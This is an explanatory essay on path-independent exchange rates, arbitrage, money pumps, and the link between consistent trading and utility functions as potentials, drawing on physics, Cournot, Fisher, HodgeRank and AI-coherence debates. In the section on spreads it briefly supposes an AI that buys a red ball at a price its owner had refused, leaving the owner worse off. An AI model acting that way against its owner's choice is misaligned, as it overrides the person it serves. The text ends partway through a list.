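# Path-Independent Exchange Rates and Utility as a Potential Function

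## What it means for exchange rates to be path-independent

An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that somebody gives or accepts for one unit of another, such as dollars for a euro or yards of cloth for a pound of tea. A set of exchange rates is path-independent if a trader who converts one good into another ends up with the same amount whatever goods come in between. Each good can then be assigned a number so that every rate is the ratio of two of these numbers. Physicists call this structure a potential, and height on a hill is a familiar example. Since the nineteenth century, economists have used the comparison to ask when a person's willingness to trade one good for another comes from a utility function, a numerical scale of how much the person prefers one holding to another.

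### Three goods and a round trip

Suppose one pound of tea trades for 4 pounds of sugar, one pound of sugar for 5 yards of calico (a plain cotton cloth), and 20 yards of calico for one pound of tea. Each trade can also be made in reverse at the same rate. A trader who starts with a pound of tea can get 4 pounds of sugar, trade those for 20 yards of calico, and buy back exactly one pound of tea. The product of the three rates is 4 × 5 × 1/20 = 1.

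If a pound of sugar instead trades for 6 yards of calico and the other two rates stay the same, the same trip turns one pound of tea into 4 pounds of sugar, then 24 yards of calico, then 1.2 pounds of tea, and the trader can repeat it. If sugar trades for only 4 yards, the trip returns 0.8 pounds of tea, but the reverse trip turns one pound of tea into 20 yards of calico, then 5 pounds of sugar, then 1.25 pounds of tea. The trader can therefore profit in one direction if the product of the rates is above one, and in the other if it is below one. Economists call trades that yield a sure gain at the quoted rates arbitrage, which is impossible here only if the product is exactly one.

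A sequence of trades that ends in the good it started with is a loop. Path independence concerns sequences that end in a different good. At the original rates, a pound of tea trades for 20 yards of calico directly, and for 4 × 5 = 20 yards by way of sugar. When the rate for sugar rises to 6 yards, trading through sugar gives 24 yards, while the direct trade still gives 20.

At the original rates, the trader can also price everything in calico, which makes calico the numeraire. Calico then has the number 1, sugar 5 and tea 20. These numbers are values, which means that each good has one positive number and each exchange rate is the ratio of two of them. The ratio of tea to sugar, 20/5 = 4, matches the market rate even though the trader did not use that rate in the pricing. At the altered rates, sugar has the number 6 and tea 20, which implies 3.33 pounds of sugar for a pound of tea, but the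 market rate is 4. No other choice of numbers would match all the altered rates, because ratios of fixed numbers always cancel around a loop: (tea/sugar) × (sugar/calico) × (calico/tea) = 1.

Ellerman (1990), in *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization*, states that for any number of goods, values exist if and only if the rates are path-independent, which holds if and only if the rates multiply to one around every loop. He traces the condition to the economist Augustin Cournot in 1838. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so "multiplies to one" becomes "adds to zero". In the tea market, base-ten logarithms give 0.602 + 0.699 − 1.301 = 0. *Hodge-Compositional Edge Gaussian Processes* (2023), a machine-learning paper that uses currency data, writes the condition for three currencies in this additive form, which is the one that matches physics.

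A person, like a market, can have an exchange rate between two goods. In *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices* (1892), the economist Irving Fisher imagined a person who values 2 pounds of sugar as much as 10 yards of calico. That person's exchange rate is 5 yards of calico per pound of sugar, whatever the shops charge. A bundle is what a person holds at one time, such as 2 pounds of tea and 10 yards of calico. A utility function assigns a number to each bundle, with higher numbers for bundles the person prefers.

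### Work on a hill and in an electric field

In physics, work is force multiplied by the distance moved along the line of the force. Math Insight's *An introduction to conservative vector fields* uses the example of carrying a heavy box up to a bedroom by either a gentle front staircase or a steep back one. The work against gravity is the same on both. It would still be the same after a detour to a neighbour's house and up and down a tree in the garden, because moving sideways takes no work against gravity and going back down cancels the work of climbing.

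An electric field around charges at rest behaves the same way. Pushing a charge against the field takes energy, letting it drift back releases energy, and the net energy needed to move it from A to B does not depend on the route. In a circuit, the counterpart of height is electric potential, and voltages are differences in potential. They add to zero around any closed loop, a rule Gustav Kirchhoff published in 1847. Ellerman (2019) treats Kirchhoff's rule and Cournot's as one theorem, applied to sums of voltages in a circuit and to products of exchange rates in a market.

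Work is equal along all paths between the same two points exactly when it is zero around every loop. This follows because work adds up along consecutive stretches of a path, and going back along a stretch reverses the sign of its work. W(p) denotes the total work along a path p.

- Suppose every loop totals zero, and let p and q be two paths from A to B. Going out along p and back along q makes a loop, so W(p) − W(q) = 0, and the two paths have the same total.
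- Suppose instead that any two paths with the same endpoints have the same total. Take a loop and pick two points A and B on it. The loop runs from A to B along some path p and returns to A along another. Call that return path, walked in the opposite direction, q. Both p and q run from A to B, so W(p) = W(q), and the loop's total, W(p) − W(q), is zero.

*Path independence*, a Harvard lecture handout by Knill, proves the equivalence by cutting a loop in two in this way. The same proof works for trade if W is the sum of the logarithms of the rates, because reversing a trade replaces its rate with the reciprocal, which flips the sign of the logarithm. The proof requires reversibility. Friction violates this condition by taking energy in both directions, and a money changer who buys at one rate and sells at another similarly takes some of a traveller's money each way.

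If the totals are path-independent, we can give any starting point a height of zero and every other point a height equal to the total along any path from the start. Each point gets only one height because all those paths have the same total. Math Insight's example is a field whose arrow at the point (x, y) is itself (x, y), so the push grows with distance from the centre. Over a walk of x units from the centre along the horizontal axis, the push rises steadily from 0 to x, so it averages x/2 and contributes x²/2. Walking y units up from there contributes y²/2. The height, or potential, is therefore (x² + y²)/2. It is 9 at (3, −3) and 10 at (2, 4), so the work from the first point to the second is 1 on every route.

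UCF's *Conservative and Non-Conservative Forces*, a chapter of a university physics course, describes by contrast a force whose horizontal part is 5y newtons and whose vertical part is 10x newtons, with distances in metres. Suppose an object moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the sides of a one-metre square. If it goes right and then up, the force does no work on the first side and 10 joules on the second. If it goes up and then right, the force does no work on the first side and 5 joules on the second. Over a full circuit of the square, the force does 5 joules of net work in one direction and −5 in the other, so no assignment of heights to the corners can account for the work. A field that does have a potential is called conservative.

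The starting point can be chosen freely. OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, explains in a chapter summary that only differences of potential energy have physical meaning, so the zero can go wherever is convenient. The numeraire can be chosen just as freely. Pricing in tea instead of calico gives tea 1, sugar 0.25 and calico 0.05. This divides all three prices by 20 and shifts their logarithms by the same constant, leaving every exchange rate unchanged.

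### Matching the two columns

Fisher drew up a table comparing mechanics with economics. He paired a particle with an individual, space with commodities, force with marginal utility (the extra utility from a little more of a good), work with disutility (the burden of producing goods or paying for them), and energy with utility. The version below adapts his table to trade between bundles. It pairs work with payment and potential with utility, and replaces marginal utility with the marginal rate, the exchange rate an agent would just accept for a very small trade, given what the agent holds now. A marginal rate is the ratio of two marginal utilities, and unlike either of them, it appears directly in an offer to trade.

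| Physics | Trade |
|---|---|
| Position of a particle | Bundle that an agent holds |
| Force at that position | Marginal rate at that bundle |
| Work along a path | Payment over a series of small trades |
| Potential | Utility |

Utility corresponds to potential energy with its sign reversed, because forces push towards lower potential energy, whereas people trade towards higher utility. Fisher therefore puts minimum potential where an individual's gain is greatest.

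The match is exact only under conditions that have to be checked, as Fisher knew. An arrow at each bundle can show the direction in which a person's utility would rise fastest and how fast it would rise. Fisher points out that these arrows add up to a total utility only if there are surfaces that cross them all at right angles, as contour lines cross the line of steepest ascent, and only if the arrows' lengths fit the spacing of those surfaces. Otherwise, he concludes, "there is no such quantity as total utility or gain". Even when both conditions hold, total utility is defined only up to an arbitrary constant. Fisher infers from this that economics gives no reason to prefer optimism to pessimism, since the same choices fit a person who maximises the agreeable and one who minimises the disagreeable.

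If the domain has a hole, exchange rates can also pass a check of small loops without being path-independent. Knill's example is a vortex that circles a single missing point. Any loop that doesn't enclose the point totals zero, but one full turn around it totals 2π.

### Values are not a utility function

A list of values assigns a number to each good, while a utility function assigns a number to each bundle of goods. The difference is easy to overlook because any list of values also defines a utility function, though only a linear one. In the tea market, that function would be the worth of the bundle at market rates, or 20 × (pounds of tea) + 5 × (pounds of sugar) + (yards of calico). Someone with this utility function would be indifferent between one more pound of tea and 20 more yards of calico, however much tea they already had.

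Hardly anyone places the same value on every unit of a good. The economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, stated as a law that the benefit from a good grows more slowly than its stock. The value of a good can also depend on the stock of other goods, so giving each good its own curve that falls as its stock rises is not enough either. In Fisher's example of two brands of flour, how much a person with 20 units of one brand wants a 21st depends on how much of the other brand they have.

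A utility function can account for exchange rates that change with a person's holdings. Suppose a person's utility is pounds of tea multiplied by pounds of sugar. With 2 pounds of tea and 8 of sugar, the marginal rate is 4 pounds of sugar for a pound of tea, the same as the market's. With 4 pounds of each, it is one for one. The same utility function gives both rates, although no fixed pair of values for tea and sugar could.

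Many arguments start from consistent exchange rates, which make it possible to assign values, and end with a utility function. This step matters in debates about advanced AI because of a simple argument, which Bales describes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, that highly capable systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility (the average of utility weighted by probability). *There are no coherence theorems* disputes a premise behind such predictions, that any system wastes resources if it doesn't behave this way.

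The step can fail even for an agent whose rates are consistent at every bundle. Suppose an agent will buy or sell tea at 5 coins a pound, plus 5 for each pound of sugar it holds, and sugar at 5 coins a pound, plus 10 for each pound of tea it holds. It will also swap small amounts of tea and sugar directly, at the ratio of the two prices. When it holds a pound of each, tea is worth 10 coins a pound and sugar 15, so a little tea swaps for two-thirds as much sugar. At these rates, trading coins for tea, tea for sugar, and sugar for coins returns exactly the original number of coins. The same holds at any other bundle, so a tester who tried only small loops at fixed holdings would find no inconsistency.

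Now suppose the agent's holdings change as it trades. It starts with only coins and buys a pound of tea for 5, then a pound of sugar for 15. It sells the tea for 10, the rate when it still has the sugar, and then sells the sugar for 5. It has paid 20 coins and received 15, so it ends with only coins again, but 5 fewer. The same arithmetic produces the 5 joules around the square in the physics chapter. Economists call such a sequence a money pump because the agent accepts each trade, yet together the trades leave it with less of something and no more of anything else. If the agent prefers more coins to fewer, no utility function can make all of those trades acceptable.

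## Fixed exchange rates: checking the loops and computing the values

In the simplest case, every exchange rate stays the same however much anyone trades, and every trade can be reversed at the same rate. Deriving a single scale from exchange rates is more complicated when the rates change with a trader's holdings.

In the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a character named Alice values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 apples and a strawberry at 0.1 apples. Each row of the following table shows what one piece of fruit trades for at these values.

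| Give one | Apples | Oranges | Plums | Strawberries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Orange | 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Plum | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| Strawberry | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |

Someone who has only the table can recover the values, or find out that there are none, in three steps.

1. Check each pair in both directions. The two rates must be reciprocals: if an orange buys 2 apples, an apple must buy half an orange.
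2. Choose a numeraire and give it the value 1. The value of every other good is the amount of the numeraire that one unit of it buys. If the table has no direct rate, multiply the rates along a chain of trades.
3. Check every rate that the second step did not use. Each must equal the ratio of two of the values.

With apples as the numeraire, the apple column gives values of 2 for an orange, 0.5 for a plum and 0.1 for a strawberry. The ratios of these values match the table's rates for the other three pairs: 2/0.5 = 4 plums for an orange, 2/0.1 = 20 strawberries for an orange, and 0.5/0.1 = 5 strawberries for a plum.

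Elsewhere in the essay, Alice's trades fail the first step. She starts with 8 apples and an orange, trades the 8 apples for 2 more oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and an orange. She gave 4 apples for each orange but got back only 2 or 3, so her trades do not even define a single rate between the two fruits.

### The theorem and its proof

Let r(i,j) be the number of units of good j that a trader gets for one unit of good i. Each good is a point, and a line joins two goods if the table has a rate for them. Suppose the lines connect all the goods, so that a trader can exchange any good for any other in one or more trades.

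According to the theorem, if the rates multiply to one around every loop, there are positive values v such that r(i,j) = v(i)/v(j) for every pair in the table. These values are unique up to a common factor.

To construct the values, pick a numeraire b and set v(b) = 1. For any other good i, pick a path of trades from i to b, and let v(i) be the product of the rates along it. Every path from i to b gives the same product because the rates multiply to one around every loop.

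These values reproduce the rates. For any pair i and j in the table, a trader can turn one unit of i into b by trading it for j and then following a path from j to b, which yields r(i,j) × v(j) units of b. Every path from i to b yields v(i), so r(i,j) × v(j) = v(i), and therefore r(i,j) = v(i)/v(j).

The values are unique up to a common factor. Suppose a second list of values, w, also fits the table. Then w(i)/w(j) = v(i)/v(j) for every pair with a rate, which rearranges to w(i)/v(i) = w(j)/v(j). The ratio of w to v is therefore the same at both ends of every line. Since the lines connect all the goods, the ratio is the same for every good, and w is v multiplied by that ratio.

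The converse also holds, because ratios of values always cancel around a loop. So a single failure in the third step rules out every possible list of values, not just the one produced in the second step.

If the goods fall into separate groups with no rates between them, each group has its own free factor, and we cannot use the table to compare goods across groups. Even in a connected table, the free factor limits what we can infer. Cournot (1838), in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, compared value to position, because an observer can locate a point only by reference to other points. If an orange goes from 2 apples to 3, we cannot tell from those two rates alone whether oranges rose or apples fell. Cournot thought that the other goods could make one explanation more probable. In the late sixteenth century, money lost about four-fifths of its value against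 other goods, while those goods kept roughly the same values relative to each other, so the likely explanation was a change in money.

### Why "no gain" is enough

A trader looks for loops that make a gain. If every trade can be reversed at the same rate, a loop that loses in one direction gains in the other, as in the tea market. So if no loop gains, none loses either, and the rates around every loop multiply to exactly one. The argument fails when dealers buy at one rate and sell at another, because the rates for the reverse loop are then no longer the inverses of the original rates.

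Cournot made this argument about silver payable in different cities, writing c(i,k) for the exchange rate between cities i and k. If c(i,k) were greater than c(i,l) × c(l,k), anyone sending money from k to i would do better by going through l, so the direct rate could not last. He ruled out the opposite inequality by taking reciprocals, which turns it into the first one with the cities relabelled, so the two sides must be equal. He added that the equality may fail temporarily, but that banking transactions continually tend to restore it.

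Ellerman (2003), in *Towards an Arbitrage Interpretation of Optimization Theory*, traces the theorem to this passage. The attribution is fair for the case Cournot considered, in which every city has a rate with every other. Cournot did not discuss pairs of cities without a direct rate, and his goods were all silver. According to Donzelli, Léon Walras later used Cournot's theory of arbitrage to explain how consistent prices emerge among many commodities. For a proof that covers any connected network of goods, Ellerman refers readers to his earlier paper *Arbitrage Theory* (1984). *Exchange Rates and the Matrix-Tree Theorem* (1994) derives the same result for networks of currencies and calls the ratio of two values a "potential quotient".

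These derivations write the ratio differently. Ellerman divides the value of the good given by the value of the good received, as above. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) writes the same exchange rate as π(j)/π(i), so its π is the reciprocal of value, and an apple has twice the π of an orange.

### Logarithms and Kirchhoff's voltage law

Let u(i), the height of good i, be the logarithm of v(i). The theorem then becomes log r(i,j) = u(i) − u(j), so the logarithm of a rate is the drop in height from i to j. In base-ten logarithms, with apples at height 0, oranges are at 0.301, plums at −0.301 and strawberries at −1. Trading plums for strawberries is a drop of 0.699, and trading strawberries for apples is a climb of 1. These changes don't depend on the quantity traded, and around any loop they add up to zero.

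The heights are a potential on a network, meaning that each point has a number and the number on each line is the difference between the numbers at its two ends. In Kirchhoff's voltage law, the points are the junctions of a circuit and the lines are its wires. Ellerman points out that the numeraire corresponds to the ground, the junction that engineers set to zero volts, because the numeraire's value is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Nine years before Kirchhoff published his law, Cournot described the same structure by imagining the cities as points on a straight line, spaced by the logarithms of their exchange rates.

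Some trades can be added up without taking logarithms. Ellerman considers one-for-one swaps in which a person adds cash, known as boot, to get the more valuable good. With apples as the cash, Alice would add 0.4 apples to swap a strawberry for a plum, and 1.5 apples to swap the plum for an orange. She would want 1.9 apples back to swap the orange for a strawberry. The total is 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.9 = 0, so prices exist whose differences match the payments. These prices are unique only up to an added constant, which is weaker than being unique up to a common factor. The same payments would fit if all three prices were 5 apples higher. The amounts people would pay to upgrade therefore determine only the gaps between prices, and at least one outright purchase is needed to fix their level.

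### How many loops to check

A table with a rate for every pair of n goods has n(n−1)/2 rates, not counting the reverse directions. The number of loops grows much faster with n, but it is enough to check the triangles, which are loops of three trades. For example, a longer loop might go from apple to orange to plum to strawberry and back to apple. If the rates around the triangle of apple, orange and plum multiply to one, trading apples for plums through oranges gives the same amount as trading them directly. Dropping oranges therefore leaves the loop's product unchanged and reduces the loop to the triangle of apple, plum and strawberry. Repeating this step reduces any longer loop to a triangle.

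Some of the triangles are redundant too. It is enough to pick one good and check the triangles that include it, because this is the third step of the procedure with that good as numeraire. There is one such triangle for each pair of the other goods, so there are (n−1)(n−2)/2 checks. None of them follows from the rest, since each involves a rate that appears in no other. A table-maker can therefore choose n−1 rates freely, one for each good other than the numeraire, and must then satisfy (n−1)(n−2)/2 conditions. With four fruits, 3 of the 6 rates are free and 3 of the 4 triangles need checking. With ten goods, 9 of the 45 rates are free and 36 of the 120 triangles need checking.

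The loops never determine the n−1 free values. Cournot obtained them from what the cities owed each other. Suppose city 1 owes 102 grams of silver a year to city 2, which owes only 100 in return. For the debts to cancel without anyone shipping metal, 102 grams payable in city 1 must exchange for 100 payable in city 2. With more cities, he wrote one such equation for each, and one always followed from the others, leaving exactly n−1 independent equations. *Exchange Rates and the Matrix-Tree Theorem* also uses the balance of payments to single out one set of rates from all the arbitrage-free sets.

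If some pairs have no rate, the loops can be checked with a spanning tree instead of triangles. A spanning tree is a set of pairs that connects all n goods without forming a loop, and it always has n−1 pairs. The rates along the tree, followed outward from the numeraire, give every good a value. Each remaining rate closes one loop and adds one check, so a table with m rates needs m − (n−1) checks. If they all succeed, every rate is a ratio of values and loops of every length are consistent.

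Suppose the fruit market has no direct trade between apples and plums or between oranges and strawberries. The four remaining rates form a square. The tree from apples to oranges to plums to strawberries gives an orange the value 2, a plum 2/4 = 0.5 and a strawberry 0.5/5 = 0.1. Only the rate between strawberries and apples is left to check, and it matches because a strawberry trades for 0.1 apples.

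Checking only triangles would miss any inconsistency here, because the square contains none. If a plum bought 6 strawberries, the full loop would multiply to 0.5 × 4 × 6 × 0.1 = 1.2 instead of 1. Jiang and colleagues draw a larger network whose triangles all pass, while a loop of six steps fails. The gap in the middle of that network corresponds to the missing point in Knill's vortex. Jiang and colleagues show that checking triangles is enough if no such gap remains once every triangle is filled in.

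Gaps may be rare in dense data. In the film ratings that Netflix released for a prediction contest, 99 per cent of possible ratings were missing, because a typical viewer had rated very few films. Yet fewer than 0.22 per cent of pairs of films had no viewer who had rated both. Jiang and colleagues conclude from a theorem about random networks that a gap is unlikely in these data, provided the theorem applies to them. Trying to build a spanning tree shows whether there is a gap, without that assumption.

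### Who gains and who loses when a loop fails

In the full table, an orange buys 4 plums, a plum buys 5 strawberries, and a strawberry buys 0.05 oranges, so the rates around the loop multiply to 4 × 5 × 0.05 = 1. If a plum instead buys 6 strawberries and the other rates stay the same, a trader who starts with an orange gets 4 plums, then 24 strawberries, then 1.2 oranges, a gain of 20 per cent per round. After four rounds, the trader has more than two oranges. A trader who goes the other way gets 20 strawberries, then 3.33 plums, then 0.83 oranges, losing a sixth of the orange.

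Trading doesn't create fruit, so the first trader's gain of 0.2 oranges is someone else's loss. If one person offers all three rates, that person ends the round with 0.2 fewer oranges and the same number of plums and strawberries, so the trades form a money pump.

The loss is harder to assign if three dealers each offer one of the rates. At the original values, the orange-for-plums dealer and the strawberries-for-oranges dealer both break even. The plums-for-strawberries dealer gives 24 strawberries, worth 2.4 apples, for 4 plums, worth 2 apples. But that dealer may like plums more than the others do, in which case all three made trades they wanted, even though together they lost 0.2 oranges. Ellerman similarly observes that bookmakers can profit from the differences between people whose own probabilities are each coherent. A failed loop is therefore evidence that an agent is inconsistent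 only if the same agent accepts every trade in it.

No positive values fit the altered rates. At these rates, an orange is worth 4 plums, a plum is worth 6 strawberries and a strawberry is worth 0.05 oranges, so an orange would have to be worth 4 × 6 × 0.05 = 1.2 oranges. Its value must therefore be zero, the only number equal to 1.2 times itself. Ellerman interprets this zero in his 1990 paper as meaning that all goods would be free, because traders could generate any quantity of every good if such rates stayed fixed.

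One failed triangle does not show which of its three rates is wrong, but the triangles that include apples provide more evidence. The rates around the triangle of apple, plum and strawberry now also multiply to 2 × 6 × 0.1 = 1.2, while those around the two triangles that do not use the plum–strawberry rate still multiply to one. An error in the plum–strawberry rate would explain all four results. However, a plum might really be worth 0.6 apples, in which case the new plum–strawberry rate would be correct and the plum's rates with apples and oranges would both be wrong.

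### Repairing an inconsistent table

The logarithms around the failed orange loop add to log 1.2, or 0.079, instead of zero. Least squares removes this surplus with the smallest possible sum of squared corrections. The three corrections must be equal, because if one were larger than another, shifting a little from the larger to the smaller would reduce the sum of squares. Each logarithm therefore falls by a third of the surplus, which divides each rate by the cube root of 1.2, about 1.063. The corrected rates, which multiply to one, are 3.764 plums per orange, 5.646 strawberries per plum, and 0.0471 oranges per strawberry.

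For a table with a rate for every pair, and with equal confidence in each rate, Jiang and colleagues give a formula that needs no search. Each good's height is the average of the logarithms in its row, so its value is the geometric mean of the row, which is the nth root of the product of its n entries. In the altered fruit table, the entries in the apple row multiply to 1 × 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10 and those in the orange row to 160, so an orange is worth the fourth root of 160/10, which is 2 apples, as before. The entries in the plum row multiply to 0.75, so a plum is worth 0.523 apples. The same calculation makes a strawberry worth 0.0955 apples.

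| Trade | Altered table | Repaired table | Altered ÷ repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plum to strawberries | 6 | 5.477 | 1.095 |
| Orange to plums | 4 | 3.822 | 1.047 |
| Apple to plums | 2 | 1.911 | 1.047 |
| Strawberry to oranges | 0.05 | 0.0478 | 1.047 |
| Strawberry to apples | 0.1 | 0.0955 | 1.047 |
| Orange to apples | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With four fruits, the repair moves the altered rate halfway back from 6 to 5 on the logarithmic scale, whereas with three it moved only a third of the way. A single altered rate is one of n entries in each of two rows, so it distorts the values less as the number of goods grows.

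The last column contains what the repaired values fail to explain. The factors leading into plums, 1.047 from oranges and 1.047 from apples, multiply to 1.095, the factor leading from plums to strawberries. The factors leading from strawberries to oranges and apples also multiply to 1.095. In logarithms, the flow into each good equals the flow out. Least squares with equal weights always leaves a remainder that balances in this way, because if the flows at some good did not balance, raising or lowering that good's height would improve the fit.

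Any table of reversible rates thus splits into a consistent part, which comes from values, and a circulating part, which has no net flow at any good. Jiang and colleagues divide the circulating part further into a curl component, which makes rates inconsistent around triangles, and a harmonic component, which is consistent around every triangle and appears only around gaps in the network. They derive the split from Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that breaks flows into such components. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) calls the resulting ranking method HodgeRank and reports that a variant ranked 17,770 films from about 100 million Netflix ratings. The method measures circulation but does not show that it is an error, and Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles may be a real feature of the preferences behind the data.

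They propose the size of the circulating part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, since a small circulating part means that the values account for most of the variation in the data. This works when viewers all rate films on the same five-star scale, but it can mislead for exchange rates. In the altered orange loop, the circulating part makes up less than a tenth of one per cent of the sum of squared logarithms, although each round yields a gain of 20 per cent. Most of the variation comes from strawberries being small and oranges large. If the market instead sold plums in packs of 4 and strawberries in packs of 20, the three rates would be 1, 1.2 and 1, and the circulating part would make up a third of the total. The gain per round would still be 20 per cent, because the product of the rates around the loop does not depend on the units. That makes the product a safer measure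 of inconsistency.

The repair also depends on the weight given to each rate. Jiang and colleagues weight each pair of films by the number of viewers who compared them, and note that other weights could reflect prior knowledge of which comparisons matter. In a single triangle, weighted least squares gives each rate a share of the correction in inverse proportion to its weight. Suppose the orange–plum and strawberry–orange rates each have ten times the weight of the plum–strawberry rate, perhaps because they come from ten times as many trades. The plum–strawberry rate then gets five-sixths of the correction and falls from 6 to 5.15, while the orange–plum rate falls only from 4 to 3.94. If instead the plum–strawberry rate is certain, it stays at 6 and the other two share the correction equally, so the orange–plum rate falls to 3.65.

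Another option in the same paper is to minimise the sum of the absolute corrections instead of the sum of their squares, which makes the result less sensitive to a single large error. With equal weights, this rule puts the entire correction in the four-fruit table on the plum–strawberry rate and restores the original 5. It gives no unique answer for the orange loop alone, because every way of dividing the same surplus among the three rates has the same total. All of these repairs change the loop product from 1.2 to 1. Choosing between them requires information from outside the loops, such as how many trades each rate is based on, or whether errors tend to be rare and large or common and small.

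## When buying and selling rates differ

Most dealers charge more for a good than they will pay for it, and the gap between the two rates is called the spread. A customer who buys a good and sells it back to such a dealer therefore loses money. As long as no series of trades that returns to the starting good leaves the customer with more of it, the goods still have values consistent with the rates, but the rates determine only a range for those values.

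In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay on whether advanced AI will pursue goals, Grace (2021) imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any rate between 10 and 15 blue balls each. She considers the creature incoherent and thinks that if it became coherent, it would be more likely to value a red ball at exactly 12 blue balls than to acquire an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin.

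Whether an outsider can exploit the creature depends on what it does when it is indifferent. If it accepts either side of a trade at any price in the range, an outsider can sell it a red ball for 15 blue, buy the ball back for 10, and gain 5 blue each time. But if it declines both sides, it buys red balls only for 10 blue or less and sells them only for 15 or more. An outsider then cannot profit, because a red ball bought from the creature costs at least 15 blue and can be sold back for at most 10.

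This cautious agent's trades are consistent with any value for a red ball from 10 to 15 blue, but only in the sense that no trade it accepts is a loss at that value. If a red ball is worth 12 blue, for example, the agent gains 2 by buying one for 10 and 3 by selling one for 15. No value in this range predicts which trades the agent refuses. An agent that valued red balls at 12 would buy one for 11, which this agent won't do.

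An observer can also be unable to narrow an agent's rate beyond a range when the agent buys and sells at the same rate. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator named Robert funds every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 per life. An option at $550,000 would narrow the range whether he funded it or rejected it. Offering the cautious agent a red ball for 12 blue wouldn't narrow its range, because it refuses to buy or sell at that rate.

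### Either values or a money pump

Take an agent with a finite list of trades that it will accept in any quantity. A trade may involve several goods at once, such as 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. Exactly one of these statements is then true:

- There are positive values, one per good, at which no trade on the list is a loss. What the agent receives is always worth at least as much as what it gives.
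- Some combination of the trades is a money pump, which leaves the agent with less of some good and more of none.

This result is a theorem of the alternative, closely related to Stiemke's lemma. One half of the proof, which is short, shows that the two statements cannot both be true. If there are positive values at which no trade is a loss, then no combination of trades lowers the worth of the agent's holdings at those values. But a money pump would lower it, because every good has a positive value.

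The other half has to show that values exist whenever there is no money pump. It relies on Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. Each trade is a list of changes in the agent's holdings, so giving 8 apples for 2 oranges is (−8, 2). By Farkas's lemma, for any list of trades and any target change, either suitable quantities of the trades add up to the target, or there are prices at which no trade is a loss but the target is. Geometrically, the sums of trades form a cone, and a flat surface separates the cone from any target outside it.

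1. Add to the agent's list a gift of one unit of each good. An agent that wants every good will accept these gifts.
2. Let the target be the loss of one apple, with no other change. If trades and gifts could add up to this target, the trades without the gifts would leave the agent at least one apple short and with no more of anything, which is a money pump. Without a money pump, the target is therefore out of reach.
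3. Farkas's lemma then supplies prices at which no trade or gift is a loss, but losing an apple is. No price is negative, because the gifts are not losses, and the price of apples is above zero.
4. Do the same for every other good, and add the resulting price lists together. In the total, every good has a positive price. No trade is a loss at the total prices, because it isn't a loss at any of the prices that went into them.

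The agent must accept trades in any quantity because a money pump may need three of one trade for every two of another. Someone who pays 4 apples for a first orange and later gives up a tenth orange for 2 apples may have plenty of oranges by then. Large, indivisible trades are also a problem. When Robert has only $4 million left, he spends it on saving 8 lives and rejects an option to save 15 for $5 million. The rejected option saves more lives per dollar, but he cannot buy four-fifths of it.

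The agent must also want every good on the list, because if blue balls were a nuisance, losing 5 of them would be a benefit. And the list must include everything the agent cares about. Grace mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If the list contains only money and locations, the airline has money-pumped the traveller, but the traveller may have wanted some time in Paris. She makes a similar point about a creature that values red balls at 15 blue on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. If it regards Tuesday's red balls as a different good, it isn't inconsistent. An AI with such preferences may still leave its owner worse off. If you refuse a red ball at $13 and your AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better.

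### What Alice's trades require

The theorem explains why Alice lost apples when she bought 2 oranges for 8 apples and then sold one orange for 2 apples and the other for 3. Her purchase avoids a loss only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, her first sale only if it is worth at most 2, and her second only if it is worth at most 3. No value satisfies all three conditions, so a money pump must exist, and making each trade once is an example. If an outsider had bought both oranges at 2 apples each, Alice would have lost 4 apples instead of 3.

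*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* claims without proof that with any number of fruits, too, Alice could have rearranged her trades and come out ahead if no values fit them. The theorem proves this if she can make part of a trade. We can scale the money pump down until it uses no more of any trade than Alice actually made. If she leaves out that much of each trade, she avoids the pump's loss, and so ends with more of some fruit and no less of any other. The essay describes the gain as strictly more fruit "across all categories", but the theorem can guarantee only a gain like the one in the essay's own illustration, which is one more orange, two more strawberries, and the same number of plums and apples.

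### A money pump through three colours

Even an agent that always sells a good for more than it pays can lose. Let the cautious agent trade green balls in addition to red and blue ones, at these prices:

| Ball | Agent buys for | Agent sells for |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 blue | 15 blue |
| Green | 2 red | 3 red |
| Green | 50 blue | 60 blue |

An outsider who trades back and forth between any two colours ends up with less than they started with. But an outsider with a green ball can trade it to the agent for 50 blue balls, trade 45 of those for 3 red balls, and trade the red balls for the green one. The outsider then has the green ball back, plus 5 of the agent's blue balls.

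Each row of the table fits some set of values, but no single set fits all the rows. If the agent doesn't lose when it sells, a green ball is worth at most 3 red balls and a red ball at most 15 blue, so a green ball is worth at most 45 blue, but the agent pays 50 blue for one.

A spread can absorb an inconsistency between rates only if it is wide enough. The midpoints of the first two rows, 12.5 blue for a red ball and 2.5 red for a green one, imply 31.25 blue for a green ball, but the midpoint of the third row is 55. The agent could eliminate this loop by paying at most 45 blue for a green ball, charging at least 16.67 blue for a red one, or charging at least 3.33 red for a green one.

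### Finding a money pump without listing the loops

When every trade swaps one good for another, a money pump exists only if the rates around some loop multiply to more than one for the outsider. Taking the logarithm of each rate and reversing its sign turns such a loop into a negative cycle, which is a loop whose total length is below zero. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes through a network, detects negative cycles by lowering upper limits on the goods' values rather than checking every loop.

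1. Choose a numeraire from which an outsider can reach every other good, and cap its value at 1. The other goods start with no cap.
2. Go through the agent's offers. If the agent sells a good at some price, the good can be worth no more than that price, reckoned at the current cap of whatever the agent receives. Lower the good's cap if this limit is below it. Offers to buy count as well, because buying a green ball for 50 blue is the same as selling 50 blue for a green ball.
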